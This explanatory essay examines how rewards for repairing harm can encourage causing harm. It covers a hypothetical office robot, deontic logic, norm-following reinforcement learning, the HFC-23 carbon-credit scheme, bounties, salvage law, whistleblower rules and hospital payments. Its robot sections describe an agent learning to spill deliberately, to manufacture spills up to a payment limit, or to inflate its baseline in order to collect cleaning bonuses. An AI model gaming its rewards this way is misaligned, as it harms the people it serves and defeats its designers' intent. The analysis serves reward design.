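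The robot gains from the lock because the penalty depends on what the robot *could* do. If the penalty depended only on whether the floor is wet, the robot couldn't reduce it by restricting its own options. Replacing the stepwise baseline with the inaction baseline wouldn't remove the incentive, because the robot would then be compared with one that stayed seven steps away.

Armstrong also thought the red-light case showed that an impact measure has to account for what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is terrible and startling a pigeon is not. Krakovna replied that a measure of lost options already separates the two, because a death removes more options. Alex Turner pointed out that a vase breaking on the other side of the planet would not affect the agent's options. Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably need some knowledge of meaning, though agents might learn it by observing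 how people have arranged the world. A designer who rewards repair needs this knowledge anyway.

### Duties that arise from a breach

The rule "Do not break it; if you break it, mend it" combines a duty with a second duty that applies only if someone breaches the first. Philosophers call the second a contrary-to-duty obligation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines as an obligation about what ought to be the case if something wrong is true.

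Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are hard to express in logic. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) presents his example, in which Jones ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't go. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.

The office robot can be in the same position:

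- The robot ought not to spill coffee.
- It ought to be that if the robot doesn't spill coffee, it doesn't mop.
- If the robot spills coffee, it ought to mop.
- The robot spills coffee.

These four statements seem consistent, but they can't all be true in standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, which doesn't allow contradictory duties. The duty not to spill and the duty not to mop if nothing is spilled together imply that the robot ought not to mop. The spill and the duty to mop after a spill imply that it ought to mop.

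Carmo and Jones (2002) avoid the contradiction by separating ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally the robot neither spills nor mops, but once it has spilled, its actual obligation is to mop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" means the same thing in both cases and that the obligations merely apply at different times. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't run into the contradiction, because it chooses the best action from its present state. The designer has to set the rewards so that not spilling is best before a spill and mopping is best after one.

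Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, combine a duty and its remedy in a single norm,

A ⊗ B,

which means that A is obligatory and that B makes up for a failure to do A. Unlike an ordinary "A or B", the order matters. The norm can also be longer, for example "do not spill ⊗ clean up ⊗ call a cleaner".

They grade an outcome as ideal if nobody has violated the norm, sub-ideal if someone has violated the main duty but carried out a remedy, and non-ideal if someone has violated it without carrying out a remedy. For the robot, this ranks no harm first, then repaired harm, then unrepaired harm, which is the order a designer wants.

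The grading depends on treating the duty and the remedy as one norm. If they are separate norms, a robot that spills and mops has violated the rule against spilling, which has no remedy of its own, so the outcome is graded non-ideal, the same as leaving the spill. A designer who only counts broken rules could make the same mistake. Governatori and Rotolo's grades also have no magnitudes, so a designer can't use them to decide how large a charge or payment should be.

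### Training agents to make amends

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, attached numbers to such norms. They started from the restraining bolt, a technique that gives an agent extra reward for satisfying rules written in a formal logic. But an agent satisfies a rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" even when it is nowhere near a tree, so it can collect more reward by dragging out the task. In their example, no single reward works, because a travelling merchant would need more than about 103 per step to obey the rule but less than about 60 to finish the journey instead of stalling.

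They therefore penalized violations instead. In one experiment, the merchant was supposed to avoid dangerous areas and to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it there. The penalty was 5 for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. Counting only these penalties, the merchant scores 0 for staying out, −5 for entering but handing over its goods when attacked, and −125 for entering and keeping them. Governatori and Rotolo's grades put these outcomes in the same order.

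The map forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. Each new violation brought a new penalty, so the merchant then avoided a second dangerous area, even though going through would have brought it more resources. With a single penalty for the whole journey, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area after entering the first. A robot that has already spilled one cup should likewise lose reward for spilling another.

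*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) used the method with neural networks in Pac-Man. One norm forbade eating ghosts, and another required the agent to give up a turn if it ate one. A third, with higher priority, required it to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, so some violations were unavoidable. With the better of two training methods, agents ate about 1.10 ghosts per game, compared with 3.64 for agents trained without norms. They failed to give up the turn about 0.003 times per game.

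The agents therefore learned to make amends without committing many unnecessary violations. But giving up a turn doesn't bring back the ghost, and it earned the agents nothing. The experiment supports penalizing an agent that fails to make amends, but it doesn't test giving an agent a bonus for making them.

Finding the right penalties is also hard. According to AIhub, a website that covers AI research, the 2024 method relied on trial and error. A later method calculates the penalties, but it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for just two norms. Under a strict ranking, no amount of other benefit can justify more violations of the top norm, so a self-driving car that must above all avoid collisions will never leave the garage. In the Pac-Man experiments, the agent could therefore violate a high-priority norm slightly more often if this greatly reduced violations of a lower one.

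A well-trained agent rarely causes harm, so ordinary testing may never show whether it repairs the harm it does cause. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a check in which the tester forces the agent to violate the main duty, then verifies that the second duty holds from that point. For the office robot, this could mean making its arm knock over a cup and watching what it does next.

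### Values for the office robot

Suppose the robot earns the bonus of 5 for cleaning up any spill, including its own, and loses 6 for each spill it causes, whether or not it cleans up. The efforts are the same as before, and the last column shows the case where the cup is in the robot's way.

| Outcome | Deliberate spill | Accident | Cup in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spill | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Spill, then clean up | −3 | −2 | −2 |
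| Spill, then leave it | −7 | −6 | −6 |

The returns fall from top to bottom in every column, so the ranking holds in all three situations. In the deliberate-spill case, the plain bonus gives 0 for no spill, 3 for a repaired spill and −1 for a neglected one, so a repaired spill ranks above no spill. Withholding the bonus when the agent repairs its own damage changes these returns to 0, −2 and −1, so a neglected spill ranks above a repaired one.

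In general, let u be the payment for cleaning up, h the charge for causing the spill, and c and f the efforts of spilling and cleaning. Repair is better than neglect if u > f, and no harm is better than harm followed by repair if u < h + c + f. Both conditions hold when

f < u < h + c + f.

Without the charge, the payment had to lie between f and c + f. The charge widens this range by h. It discourages spilling without discouraging repair, because the robot loses the 6 when it spills, before it decides whether to clean up.

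If knocking something over saves effort, c is negative. For the cup in the way, c is −1, so the payment has to be below 6 − 1 + 1 = 6.

The remaining flaw is that the robot earns the same 5 whether it cleans up at once or hours later. Adding the earlier charge of 2 per dirty step fixes this. A deliberate spill then gives −5 if the robot cleans up in the next step, −13 if the floor stays dirty for five steps, and −27 if it stays dirty for all ten.

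### Can repair clear the account?

With the values in the table, a robot that has an accident and cleans up still ends at −2. The designer could give full credit for the repair by raising the reward for cleaning to 7, so that the robot ends at −6 + 7 − 1 = 0. Spilling deliberately and then cleaning up would still leave it at −1. But if a cup were in its way, the robot would now get 0 for knocking it over and cleaning up, compared with −1 for going round it, so it would stop being careful. Full credit is safe only if the agent can't save effort by causing harm.

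Krakovna's cases nevertheless make full credit look reasonable. If an agent opens a door and closes it before the wind gets in, or accelerates and then stops at the light, it seems wrong to penalise it. In both cases, though, the agent removes a danger before anyone is harmed. By the time an agent cleans up a spill, the floor has been dangerous for a while and someone may have slipped. This difference favours full credit for removing a danger in time and only partial credit for repairing actual damage. The distinction is not always clear, since a driver who speeds towards red lights and brakes late puts people at risk even when nobody is hurt. Courts face a related question when a rescuer caused the danger.

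People can also disagree about whether causing harm and then repairing it is acceptable or still wrong. Governatori and Rotolo say that the person subject to a norm can read it as "do x or you will be sanctioned", and that even the second option can be acceptable as an exception. An agent that maximizes its return treats the charge this way, causing harm whenever harm and repair together give a higher return than avoiding the harm. If going round the cup took an effort of 3 instead of 1, the robot in the table would knock it over and clean up, for a return of −2 instead of −3. A designer who thinks this is wrong can raise the charge, but if the charge is high enough, the robot will refuse to move through an office with cups in it.

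## Can the agent shift the baseline it is paid against? Evidence from carbon credits and animal bounties

A difference reward for the office robot depends on an estimate of how many spills there would have been without it. Outside a simulator, that estimate would probably come from records of earlier spills, some of which the robot may have caused. If the robot can raise the estimate by spilling more, it can earn credit for repairing harm that would not have happened without the robot.

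Under a United Nations scheme of this kind, chemical factories in developing countries earned money for several years by destroying a waste gas that they also produced. They had to file regular monitoring reports, which show what some of them did when the payments stopped.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Factories that make it also produce a little HFC-23, which most of them have no use for. The amount depends on how they run the plant. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, written by the scheme's technical advisers, gives a range of 1.4 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Factories in developing countries used to release the HFC-23 into the air, although they could have burned it.

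The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, limited the emissions of industrialized countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let those countries meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries, with one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. The treaty rated the warming effect of HFC-23 at 11,700 times that of carbon dioxide, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 such projects received 540 million credits, and that this kind of project earned about a third of all CDM credits.

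The table shows the finances of a Chinese plant in 2010, calculated with figures from Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, an analysis by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency. The plant makes 2.88 tonnes of waste gas per 100 tonnes of refrigerant and sells its credits for €8 each. China taxed revenue from the credits at 65 percent.

| For each tonne of refrigerant | Euros |
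|---|---|
| Credits for destroying the waste gas | 2,696 |
| Credits after tax | 943 |
| Cost of destroying the waste gas | 57 |
| Sale of the refrigerant | 1,626 |
| Sale of the refrigerant, less raw materials | 600 |

After tax and the cost of destruction, the plant gained €886 from the waste and €600 from the product. If it had thrown the refrigerant away, it would have lost about €140 per tonne, counting only raw materials. An untaxed plant would have gained about €1,600 by throwing it away. Credits were sometimes worth much more than €8, and their price peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

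Regulators knew about the danger early. In September 2004, the CDM Executive Board, which ran the scheme, ordered a review of the rules for these projects, according to a technical paper by the UNFCCC (2005), the UN's climate body. A month later, the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, calculated that credits could reduce the cost of making the refrigerant by between 61 and 267 percent. With a reduction above 100 percent, a factory would make money even if it gave the refrigerant away.

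### Three safeguards

The Board responded by limiting the credits a plant could earn. In the version set out in the CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, the limit for a year was, apart from small deductions for the energy used,

11,700 × w × Q.

Q was the lower of the year's refrigerant production and the plant's highest annual production in the last three years up to 2004. The waste ratio w was the plant's lowest in those years, capped at 3 percent. Only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could take part, which excluded new plants.

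Munnings and colleagues point out that regulators first announced the scheme in 2003 but used production data through 2004, so managers had time to inflate their baselines. The production limit was easier to inflate than w. A plant could raise its production limit with a single unusually busy year, because the rule used the highest figure. The rule used the lowest figure for w, so a plant would have had to be wasteful in all three years to raise it, and 2002 was already over. If a designer has to use past behaviour as a baseline, taking the year least favourable to the agent leaves less room for manipulation.

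Plants nevertheless treated the limits as targets. According to the CDM Methodologies Panel, twelve plants stopped making refrigerant when they reached their production limit, six made more and two made less. In 2010, the campaign group CDM Watch (now Carbon Market Watch) asked the UN to tighten the rules. Its request, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, describes one Chinese plant that made a fairly steady 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit. The plant then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

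The request also found that eleven plants kept their waste ratio at or just above the highest level that earned credits. Before the scheme, the ratio had varied much more at most plants. One plant's ratio started below its limit and was above it in every later report, perhaps because the plant's managers had worked out what the rules rewarded.

Excluding new plants worked better. Munnings and colleagues say critics were wrong to accuse the scheme of encouraging companies to build new plants, because new plants could not take part. But the Methodologies Panel warned that the rule gave companies a strong reason to keep old plants running past their normal lifetime. Those plants could take business from newer ones that probably produced less waste.

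### What plants did when they could not earn credits

A plant that reached its production limit early earned no more credits until the next crediting year, however much waste gas it destroyed. This allows a direct comparison of the same plant with and without the incentive. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it, and concluded that the scheme's rules seemed to determine most of the refrigerant production.

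Carbon Market Watch's request describes two plants, one in Mexico and one in China, whose waste ratios were above their limits when they could earn credits and well below them when they could not. The Chinese plant's limit was 1.64 percent, its lowest ratio before the scheme. Between December 2008 and April 2009, when it could earn no credits, its ratio averaged 1.1 percent.

If 1.1 percent was what the plant would have produced anyway, about a third of its credits at the 1.64 percent limit were for gas it made only because of the scheme. This estimate comes from five months at one plant, and the waste ratio also depends on how hard a plant is running and the age of its catalyst. But the plant made a typical amount of refrigerant during those months, so slower production does not explain the drop. Together with the plants that stayed just above their limits, this is strong evidence that managers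 were responding to the payments.

### The Russian plants

Russia took part in a related scheme called Joint Implementation, which gave credits for projects in countries that had emission limits. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied three large Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. In 2011, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, all three removed safeguards from their project documents and raised production of the waste gases to unprecedented levels.

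Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste at the plants increased dramatically between 2008 and 2013. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that production of the main product did not rise to match at at least two of them. Growing demand therefore can't explain the extra waste. The timing also suggests that the earlier limits had been restraining the plants, even though similar limits in the CDM worked badly.

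In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss avoids claiming fraud, saying that researchers can only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin, a Russian expert, rejects the finding. The increase is still good evidence of a response to the incentive, whatever the managers intended.

Oversight of Joint Implementation was weaker than in the CDM. National governments regulated 97 percent of its projects, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. Each credit a government issued came out of its own emissions allowance, which gave it a reason to be strict unless, like Russia, it had far more allowance than it needed. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimated that about three quarters of the scheme's credits probably did not represent additional reductions.

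### The case for the scheme

The World Bank had contracted to buy almost 130 million credits from two of the Chinese plants for €775 million. In 2010, it published a defence of the scheme, which *Ethically Bankrupt* quotes and attacks. The Bank made three main points:

- Revenue from credits did not exceed revenue from the refrigerant.
- Plants outside the scheme were less efficient, with an average waste ratio of 3.7 percent.
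- Plants that stopped at their production limit had been running close to full capacity.

After tax, the first point is true of the Chinese plant in the table, since €943 is less than €1,626. But managers care about profit, and the plant profited more from the credits. Researchers had calculated the 3.7 percent from gas concentrations in the atmosphere, not from measurements at any plant, and their lead author told the campaigners that several uncertainties could change it dramatically. The third point does not explain why a plant would shut down in April and start again on 1 May.

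Munnings and colleagues offer a better defence. Their study covers 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. Because the limits stayed fixed while the industry grew, plants may also have destroyed gas without receiving credits for it. The study compares this uncredited destruction with the credits for reductions that did not happen. The amounts below are in tonnes of HFC-23.

| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credits without a reduction | Reductions without a credit | Net change in emissions |
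|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues think the two effects probably roughly cancelled out. That conclusion depends heavily on how much gas the plants would have released without the scheme. The low case assumes that plants would gradually have started burning the gas without payment, but the researchers knew of none in a developing country that did. The high case applies growth forecasts for the whole industry, including new plants, to a group of old ones. The intermediate case uses one expert's view of how much a single plant might grow. The study gives good reason to doubt that the scheme was a disaster for the climate, but it can't establish that the effects balanced.

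Even if they did, a designer could not settle the question from the average. One plant destroying gas for free does not remove another plant's reason to make more. Likewise, an office robot that gets too little reward for cleaning on Monday can still gain by spilling something on Tuesday and cleaning it up.

### Would a correct baseline have been enough?

Schneider proposed fixing the scheme by setting a much lower benchmark for waste. Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's article, argues that a correct baseline would not be enough, because the regulator would pay even if it knew that a plant was operating only for the credits.

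Suppose a company can run a plant that emits 100 units of gas, or 10 if it burns the waste. The plant earns 10 before any credits. Burning the waste costs 5 and brings in credits worth 18. The company could instead earn 15 in a business with no emissions.

| Company's choice | Regulator's choice | Company's profit | Plant's emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other business | None needed | 15 | 0 |
| Run the plant | Refuse credits | 10 | 100 |
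| Run the plant | Issue credits | 23 | 10 |

The regulator would prefer that the company never run the plant. But once the plant is running, refusing credits means 100 units of emissions instead of 10. The company expects the regulator to give in, so it runs the plant. Calel argues that repeating the game does not help, because the company can keep producing until the regulator pays.

One weakness of the argument is that each credit lets its buyer emit more elsewhere. If the regulator issues 90 credits and buyers use them all, total emissions are 10 + 90 = 100, the same as if it had refused. A regulator that took this into account would gain nothing by giving in. Calel's argument applies better to someone who pays for repairs in cash, as the office robot's designer in effect does.

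The size of the payment also matters. In the example, the company burns its waste if it receives more than 5, but it prefers the other business unless it receives more than 10. A payment between 5 and 10 therefore gets existing plants to clean up without attracting new ones. This matches the safe range for the office robot's bonus, between f and c + f, where c, the cost of causing the harm, is here the 5 in lost profit. The CDM paid the market price of carbon, which was not based on the cost of burning the gas.

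Calel preferred that the regulator commit to refusing credits. Failing that, an international fund could pay for the reductions directly. Munnings and colleagues also see advantages in direct payment if it covers only the costs, though someone then has to provide the money without getting credits.

### How the payments ended

The UN suspended the rules for these projects in 2010. By May 2011, plants had received 288 million credits, according to CDM Watch (2011). The Board later reduced the creditable waste ratio to 1 percent. At that level, a plant with a ratio of 1.1 percent earns no extra credits by producing more waste per tonne of refrigerant, but it can still earn more by making more refrigerant, up to its production limit.

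Even this change could have created a new loophole. The Board considered allowing 1.2 percent if a plant also burned waste from production lines outside the scheme. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* describes a plant that makes 30,000 tonnes of refrigerant on lines in the scheme and 2,000 tonnes on a line outside it. At 1.2 percent, the plant would earn 702,000 extra credits a year. If the small line's waste ratio is 2 percent, its waste is equivalent to only 468,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, too little to qualify. By the same formula, the plant could qualify by raising that line's ratio to 3 percent. The panel proposed a minimum size for such lines and a deduction for any waste gas they still released.

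The European Union banned companies in its carbon market from using these credits after April 2013, and New Zealand had done so a few months earlier. The bans show that a payer can refuse such credits, but they left the problem Calel describes. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme and stopped destroying the gas.

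An obligation has since replaced much of the payment. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, took effect on 1 January 2019 (UK government, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024). Countries that have ratified it must control and report their HFC-23 emissions, and the treaty's fund can help developing countries pay for this.

The new system has a large measurement problem. According to country reports in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), factories produced 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and released only 1,003. Adding estimates for other known sources brings emissions to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes, but atmospheric measurements imply about 14,000. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel found a similar level in 2023, 16 percent below the peak of 2018 and 2019.

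Nobody has explained the gap of roughly 10,000 tonnes. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel questions whether countries' reports include every source, but it does not accuse anyone of hiding emissions. The gap means that a designer who stops paying for repairs and forbids the harm instead still needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the agent's own reports. It is not evidence that factories still make extra gas on purpose.

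### Methane credits and animal bounties

California still gives credits for capturing methane from dairy manure. The baseline is generally the methane that manure would give off in an open lagoon, which is much more than it gives off when handled dry. A dairy could therefore raise its baseline by keeping more cows or by washing more manure into lagoons. Whether credits have led dairies to do so is disputed, and a growing herd would not prove it, since dairies also expand for other reasons.

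Animal bounties are a simpler case because they usually have no baseline. The best-documented story of people breeding pests for a bounty comes from colonial Hanoi. The historian Michael Vann traced it in French archives. In 1902, the authorities began paying for rat tails. Officials later noticed live rats without tails and discovered that people were breeding rats on the edge of the city. The archives are good evidence that this happened, but not of how much it added to the rat population.

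Historians have not found convincing records from the time to support the better-known story, in which people in Delhi bred cobras for a British bounty. The economist Horst Siebert made the story famous by naming a 2001 book on perverse incentives after it.

A programme at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, provides better measurements. In 2007 and 2008, hunters there could collect $40 for each feral pig's tail. They killed more than a thousand pigs, yet researchers who estimated the population before and after found that it had grown. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors, but the researchers mainly blamed the bait that hunters put out, which fed the pigs and helped more of their young survive. Hunters also preferred large males, whose deaths do little to slow breeding. A bounty can therefore make a problem worse even if nobody intends to. Paying hunters for a smaller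 pig population would have avoided this, but the payment would have been hard to divide among them.

### From factories to trained agents

Applying the factory evidence to AI systems is an inference, because managers read the rules and plan years ahead, while a trained agent learns whatever its training rewards. The inference is most plausible where an agent can influence its own baseline and training rewards it for the later gain.

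A limit on payments would affect the office robot much as the production limit affected the factories. Suppose the designer pays the bonus of 5 for at most three spills in a ten-step shift, and any spills by visitors are already on the floor when the shift starts.

| Visitors' spills | Spills the robot makes | Robot's return | Return without making spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
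| 2 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

If visitors make fewer than three spills, the robot makes the rest itself, like the factories that produced exactly up to their limits. If visitors make a fourth spill, the robot leaves it, because cleaning it takes an effort of 1 and earns nothing. Some factories kept burning gas beyond their limits, but burning it cost them very little. A limit low enough to prevent manufactured spills will therefore leave real ones uncleaned, unless the robot has another reason to clean them.

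A limit is sound if the designer knows how much harm would occur anyway. The CDM's production and waste limits failed mainly because they were too high, and plant operators knew their own processes better than the regulators did. A designer who can count spills before installing the robot is better placed to set a limit than those regulators were.

If the robot is already working when the spills are counted, it can change the count. Suppose the limit for every later shift equals the number of spills in a trial shift. Making an extra spill in the trial takes an effort of 1 and can bring the robot 3 in each later shift when visitors make too few spills to reach the limit. The robot will learn to make extra spills in the trial only if training credits its actions there with rewards from later shifts. Ordinary training does not do this if each shift is a separate episode, but a company that copies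 its highest-earning robots could still favour the ones that spilled most in their trials.

Training methods for language models can also use a baseline that the model can shift. In AdaPO, for example, a model's wrong first answers increase its reward for corrections.

Updating the baseline can create the opposite problem, because an agent whose future pay depends on its best performance so far has a reason to hold back. Carbon Market Watch used the Chinese plant's 1.1 percent to argue for a limit of no more than 1 percent. If the managers had foreseen this, they would have had a reason to keep the plant wasteful even when it could earn no credits.

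Designers can adapt the comparison between credited and uncredited periods to test a robot. Managers knew when the credits had stopped, but a trained robot may keep spilling out of habit after the designer turns off the bonus. It would be better to train two robots, one with the bonus and one without, place them in similar offices, and compare how many new spills appear in each. New spills are a better measure than the amount of cleaning, because the robot without the bonus may never clean anything.

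## Can the party that caused the harm be excluded from payment? Rules in law, medicine and security

Chemical factories could earn credits for destroying gas that they had produced just to destroy it. Many institutions that pay for remedies try to prevent this kind of scheme by refusing to pay whoever caused the harm. A designer who could do the same would give the office robot its bonus of 5 for cleaning up visitors' spills but not its own.

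Some of these rules only withhold the reward, while others also make the wrongdoer pay for the damage. The difference determines whether someone who causes an accident still has a reason to repair it.

### Rescuers at sea

A salvor is someone who rescues a ship or its cargo from danger without a prior duty to do so, and who can then claim a reward from the owners. A 1910 treaty adopted the principle of "no cure, no pay", under which a salvor earns a reward only if the rescue succeeds, according to *International Convention on Salvage*, a summary by the IMO, the UN's shipping agency.

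*Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (Landes and Posner, 1978) gave an economic argument for such rewards. The master of a sinking ship has no time to compare offers, so the only tug within reach could demand almost the ship's full value. But if rescuers earned nothing, fewer people would be ready to help. Landes and Posner therefore favoured a reward close to the price that owners and rescuers would have agreed in a competitive market before the emergency. They also argued that a legal duty to rescue strangers could backfire, because people would avoid places where the duty might arise.

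Honest rescuers may need to be paid far more than a staged rescue costs. Suppose each attempt costs a tug owner $100,000 and one attempt in four succeeds. Tug owners will then leave the business unless each success pays at least $400,000. At that price, a salvor who secretly opened a valve on a ship and knew how to close it would succeed every time and gain $300,000 per rescue.

Under Article 18 of the 1989 Salvage Convention, in force since 1996, a salvor can lose all or part of the payment to the extent that the salvor's own fault or neglect made the rescue necessary or more difficult. A salvor who commits fraud or is otherwise dishonest can also lose all or part of the payment.

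The Convention does less to stop salvors from waiting. Under Article 13, reproduced in *The Salvage Convention 1989*, the reward depends partly on the degree of danger, so a salvor can earn more for saving a ship that is about to sink than one that has just lost power. A salvor who delays a job after taking it on may lose pay under Article 18. It is less clear whether that article applies to a passing tug that has not yet offered help, as the office robot has not when it watches a cup slide.

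"No cure, no pay" also gave salvors too little reason to prevent some harms. In the IMO's example, a salvor who tows a damaged tanker away from a vulnerable coast but then loses the ship earns nothing, despite having prevented a disaster. Article 14 of the 1989 Convention therefore covers a salvor's expenses when a ship threatens the environment, and adds up to 30 percent if the salvor prevents damage, or up to 100 percent in exceptional cases.

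American courts in the nineteenth century denied dishonest salvors a reward and could also deny them ordinary pay for their labour. In one case, salvors who wrongfully burned a wreck forfeited their claim to the cargo they had saved from it. If one of a group of salvors deliberately damaged property and nobody could discover which, everyone present could lose their pay. An innocent salvor could still earn a reward when the ship's master had wrecked it on purpose.

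How much a salvor forfeits matters a great deal when people trace only some of the harm. Suppose the office robot loses its bonus for any spill that somebody traces to it, and p is the share they trace. By making a spill and cleaning it up, it earns on average

5(1 − p) − 2,

which is positive unless people trace at least 60 percent of its spills. If it instead forfeits every bonus from the shift, and it has already cleaned three visitors' spills, being caught loses it 20. Tracing 15 percent is then enough. But in an office with no visitors the robot has no other bonuses to lose, and the threshold goes back to 60 percent.

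Forfeiture by itself also removes the robot's reason to clean up after an accident. This is less of a problem in salvage law because a shipowner at fault in a collision normally owes damages too, and rescuing the other ship reduces them.

Courts also have to decide who counts as the party at fault. In the *Kafiristan* case of the 1930s, Britain's House of Lords allowed a ship to claim a salvage reward after a collision for which another ship of the same owner was partly to blame. The rescuers had done nothing wrong, but their employer was profiting from an accident it had helped to cause. A company could profit in the same way if it were paid to have one of its robots clean up coffee that another had spilled.

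### Whistleblowers who took part

The US False Claims Act lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*, the relator can receive up to 30 percent of the money recovered, though the maximum is lower if the government takes over the case. Defendants generally owe three times the government's loss. Without an exclusion, an employee who started a $1 million fraud at a company and then reported it could collect up to $900,000, which is 30 percent of the $3 million the company would owe.

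The Ninth Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, quotes the exclusion in full. It has two parts:

- If the relator "planned and initiated" the fraud, the court may reduce the relator's share, taking into account how much the relator did to advance the case.
- If a criminal court convicts the relator of conduct arising from the relator's role in the fraud, the relator must leave the case and receives nothing.

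The second part can exclude people who had little to do with causing the fraud. Carl Schroeder was convicted for his role in submitting false time cards on a government contract, as the National Law Review recounts. He argued that the automatic exclusion should apply only to people who had planned and initiated a fraud. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the statute excludes any relator with such a conviction, even a minor participant, according to Midpage's summary of *Carl Schroeder v. United States*.

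A more recent ruling read the exclusion broadly in another way. The whistleblower, Perry, had been convicted of victimizing people recovering from addiction, a crime the government linked to a kickback scheme. According to Law360's *When Fraud Involvement Disqualifies FCA Whistleblowers* (2026), Judge Young held that the conviction did not have to be for the same fraud. The judge also found that Perry had planned and initiated the violation, and that either this or the conviction was enough to deny him a share.

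Under the US tax authority's whistleblower programme, a conviction rules out an award only if it arises from planning and initiating the scheme. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, went to prison for helping clients evade tax but still received an award of $104 million in 2012.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for determining amount of award* (2017). Under Rule 21F-16, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, the SEC excludes any penalty the whistleblower has to pay when calculating an award. It also excludes penalties on an organization whose liability rests substantially on conduct that the whistleblower "directed, planned, or initiated".

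Suppose the penalties total $10 million, of which the whistleblower owes $2 million. The largest possible award is 30 percent of the remaining $8 million, or $2.4 million. If that $8 million is owed by a company that broke the law because of the whistleblower's plan, there is no award. The whistleblower can still earn money by exposing what others did, but gains nothing by adding to the fraud.

Nobody has measured how many staged frauds these exclusions prevent, and the reports they deter are hard to observe. The people who know most about a fraud are often involved in it, and some will keep quiet if they expect to receive nothing. This is a good reason to reduce awards in proportion to blame instead of excluding everyone who took part.

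### Hospitals and complications

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, generally pays hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnoses. A complication can move the patient into a category for which Medicare pays more. Private insurers often pay for the extra treatment directly.

*Relationship Between Occurrence of Surgical Complications and Hospital Finances* (Eappen et al., 2013) examined 34,256 surgical stays in 2010 at a group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. Patients had complications in 1,820 of them. The table shows the average contribution margin, which is the hospital's revenue minus the costs that vary with each patient.

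| Insurance | Without complications | With complications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | $16,936 | $55,953 | $39,017 |
| Medicare | $1,880 | $3,629 | $1,749 |

These figures leave out fixed costs such as buildings. When the researchers included a share of fixed costs, the hospitals lost an average of $6,422 on each patient with complications and made an average of $1,013 on each patient without them. The contribution margin is the better guide for a hospital with empty beds, because a longer stay doesn't add to its fixed costs. A full hospital might earn more by giving the bed to another patient.

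The study shows that a hospital could lose income by preventing complications. The repair bonus has the same weakness in the sliding cup case. The study gives no reason to think that surgeons caused complications for money.

In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying extra for certain conditions that patients acquire in hospital, including severe pressure ulcers, injuries from falls, some catheter infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. It now calculates the payment as if the patient did not have the condition. Hospitals report whether each condition was present when the patient arrived. If their records are too poor to tell, Medicare withholds the extra payment, which gives hospitals a reason to examine new patients carefully. Medicare does pay extra if a doctor reports that there was no clinical way to tell.

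*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee et al., 2012) tested whether the rule reduced infections. The study compared trends before and after the rule took effect, using data from 398 hospitals and hospital systems between January 2006 and March 2011. It examined two kinds of catheter infection that the rule covered and, for comparison, pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the rule did not cover.

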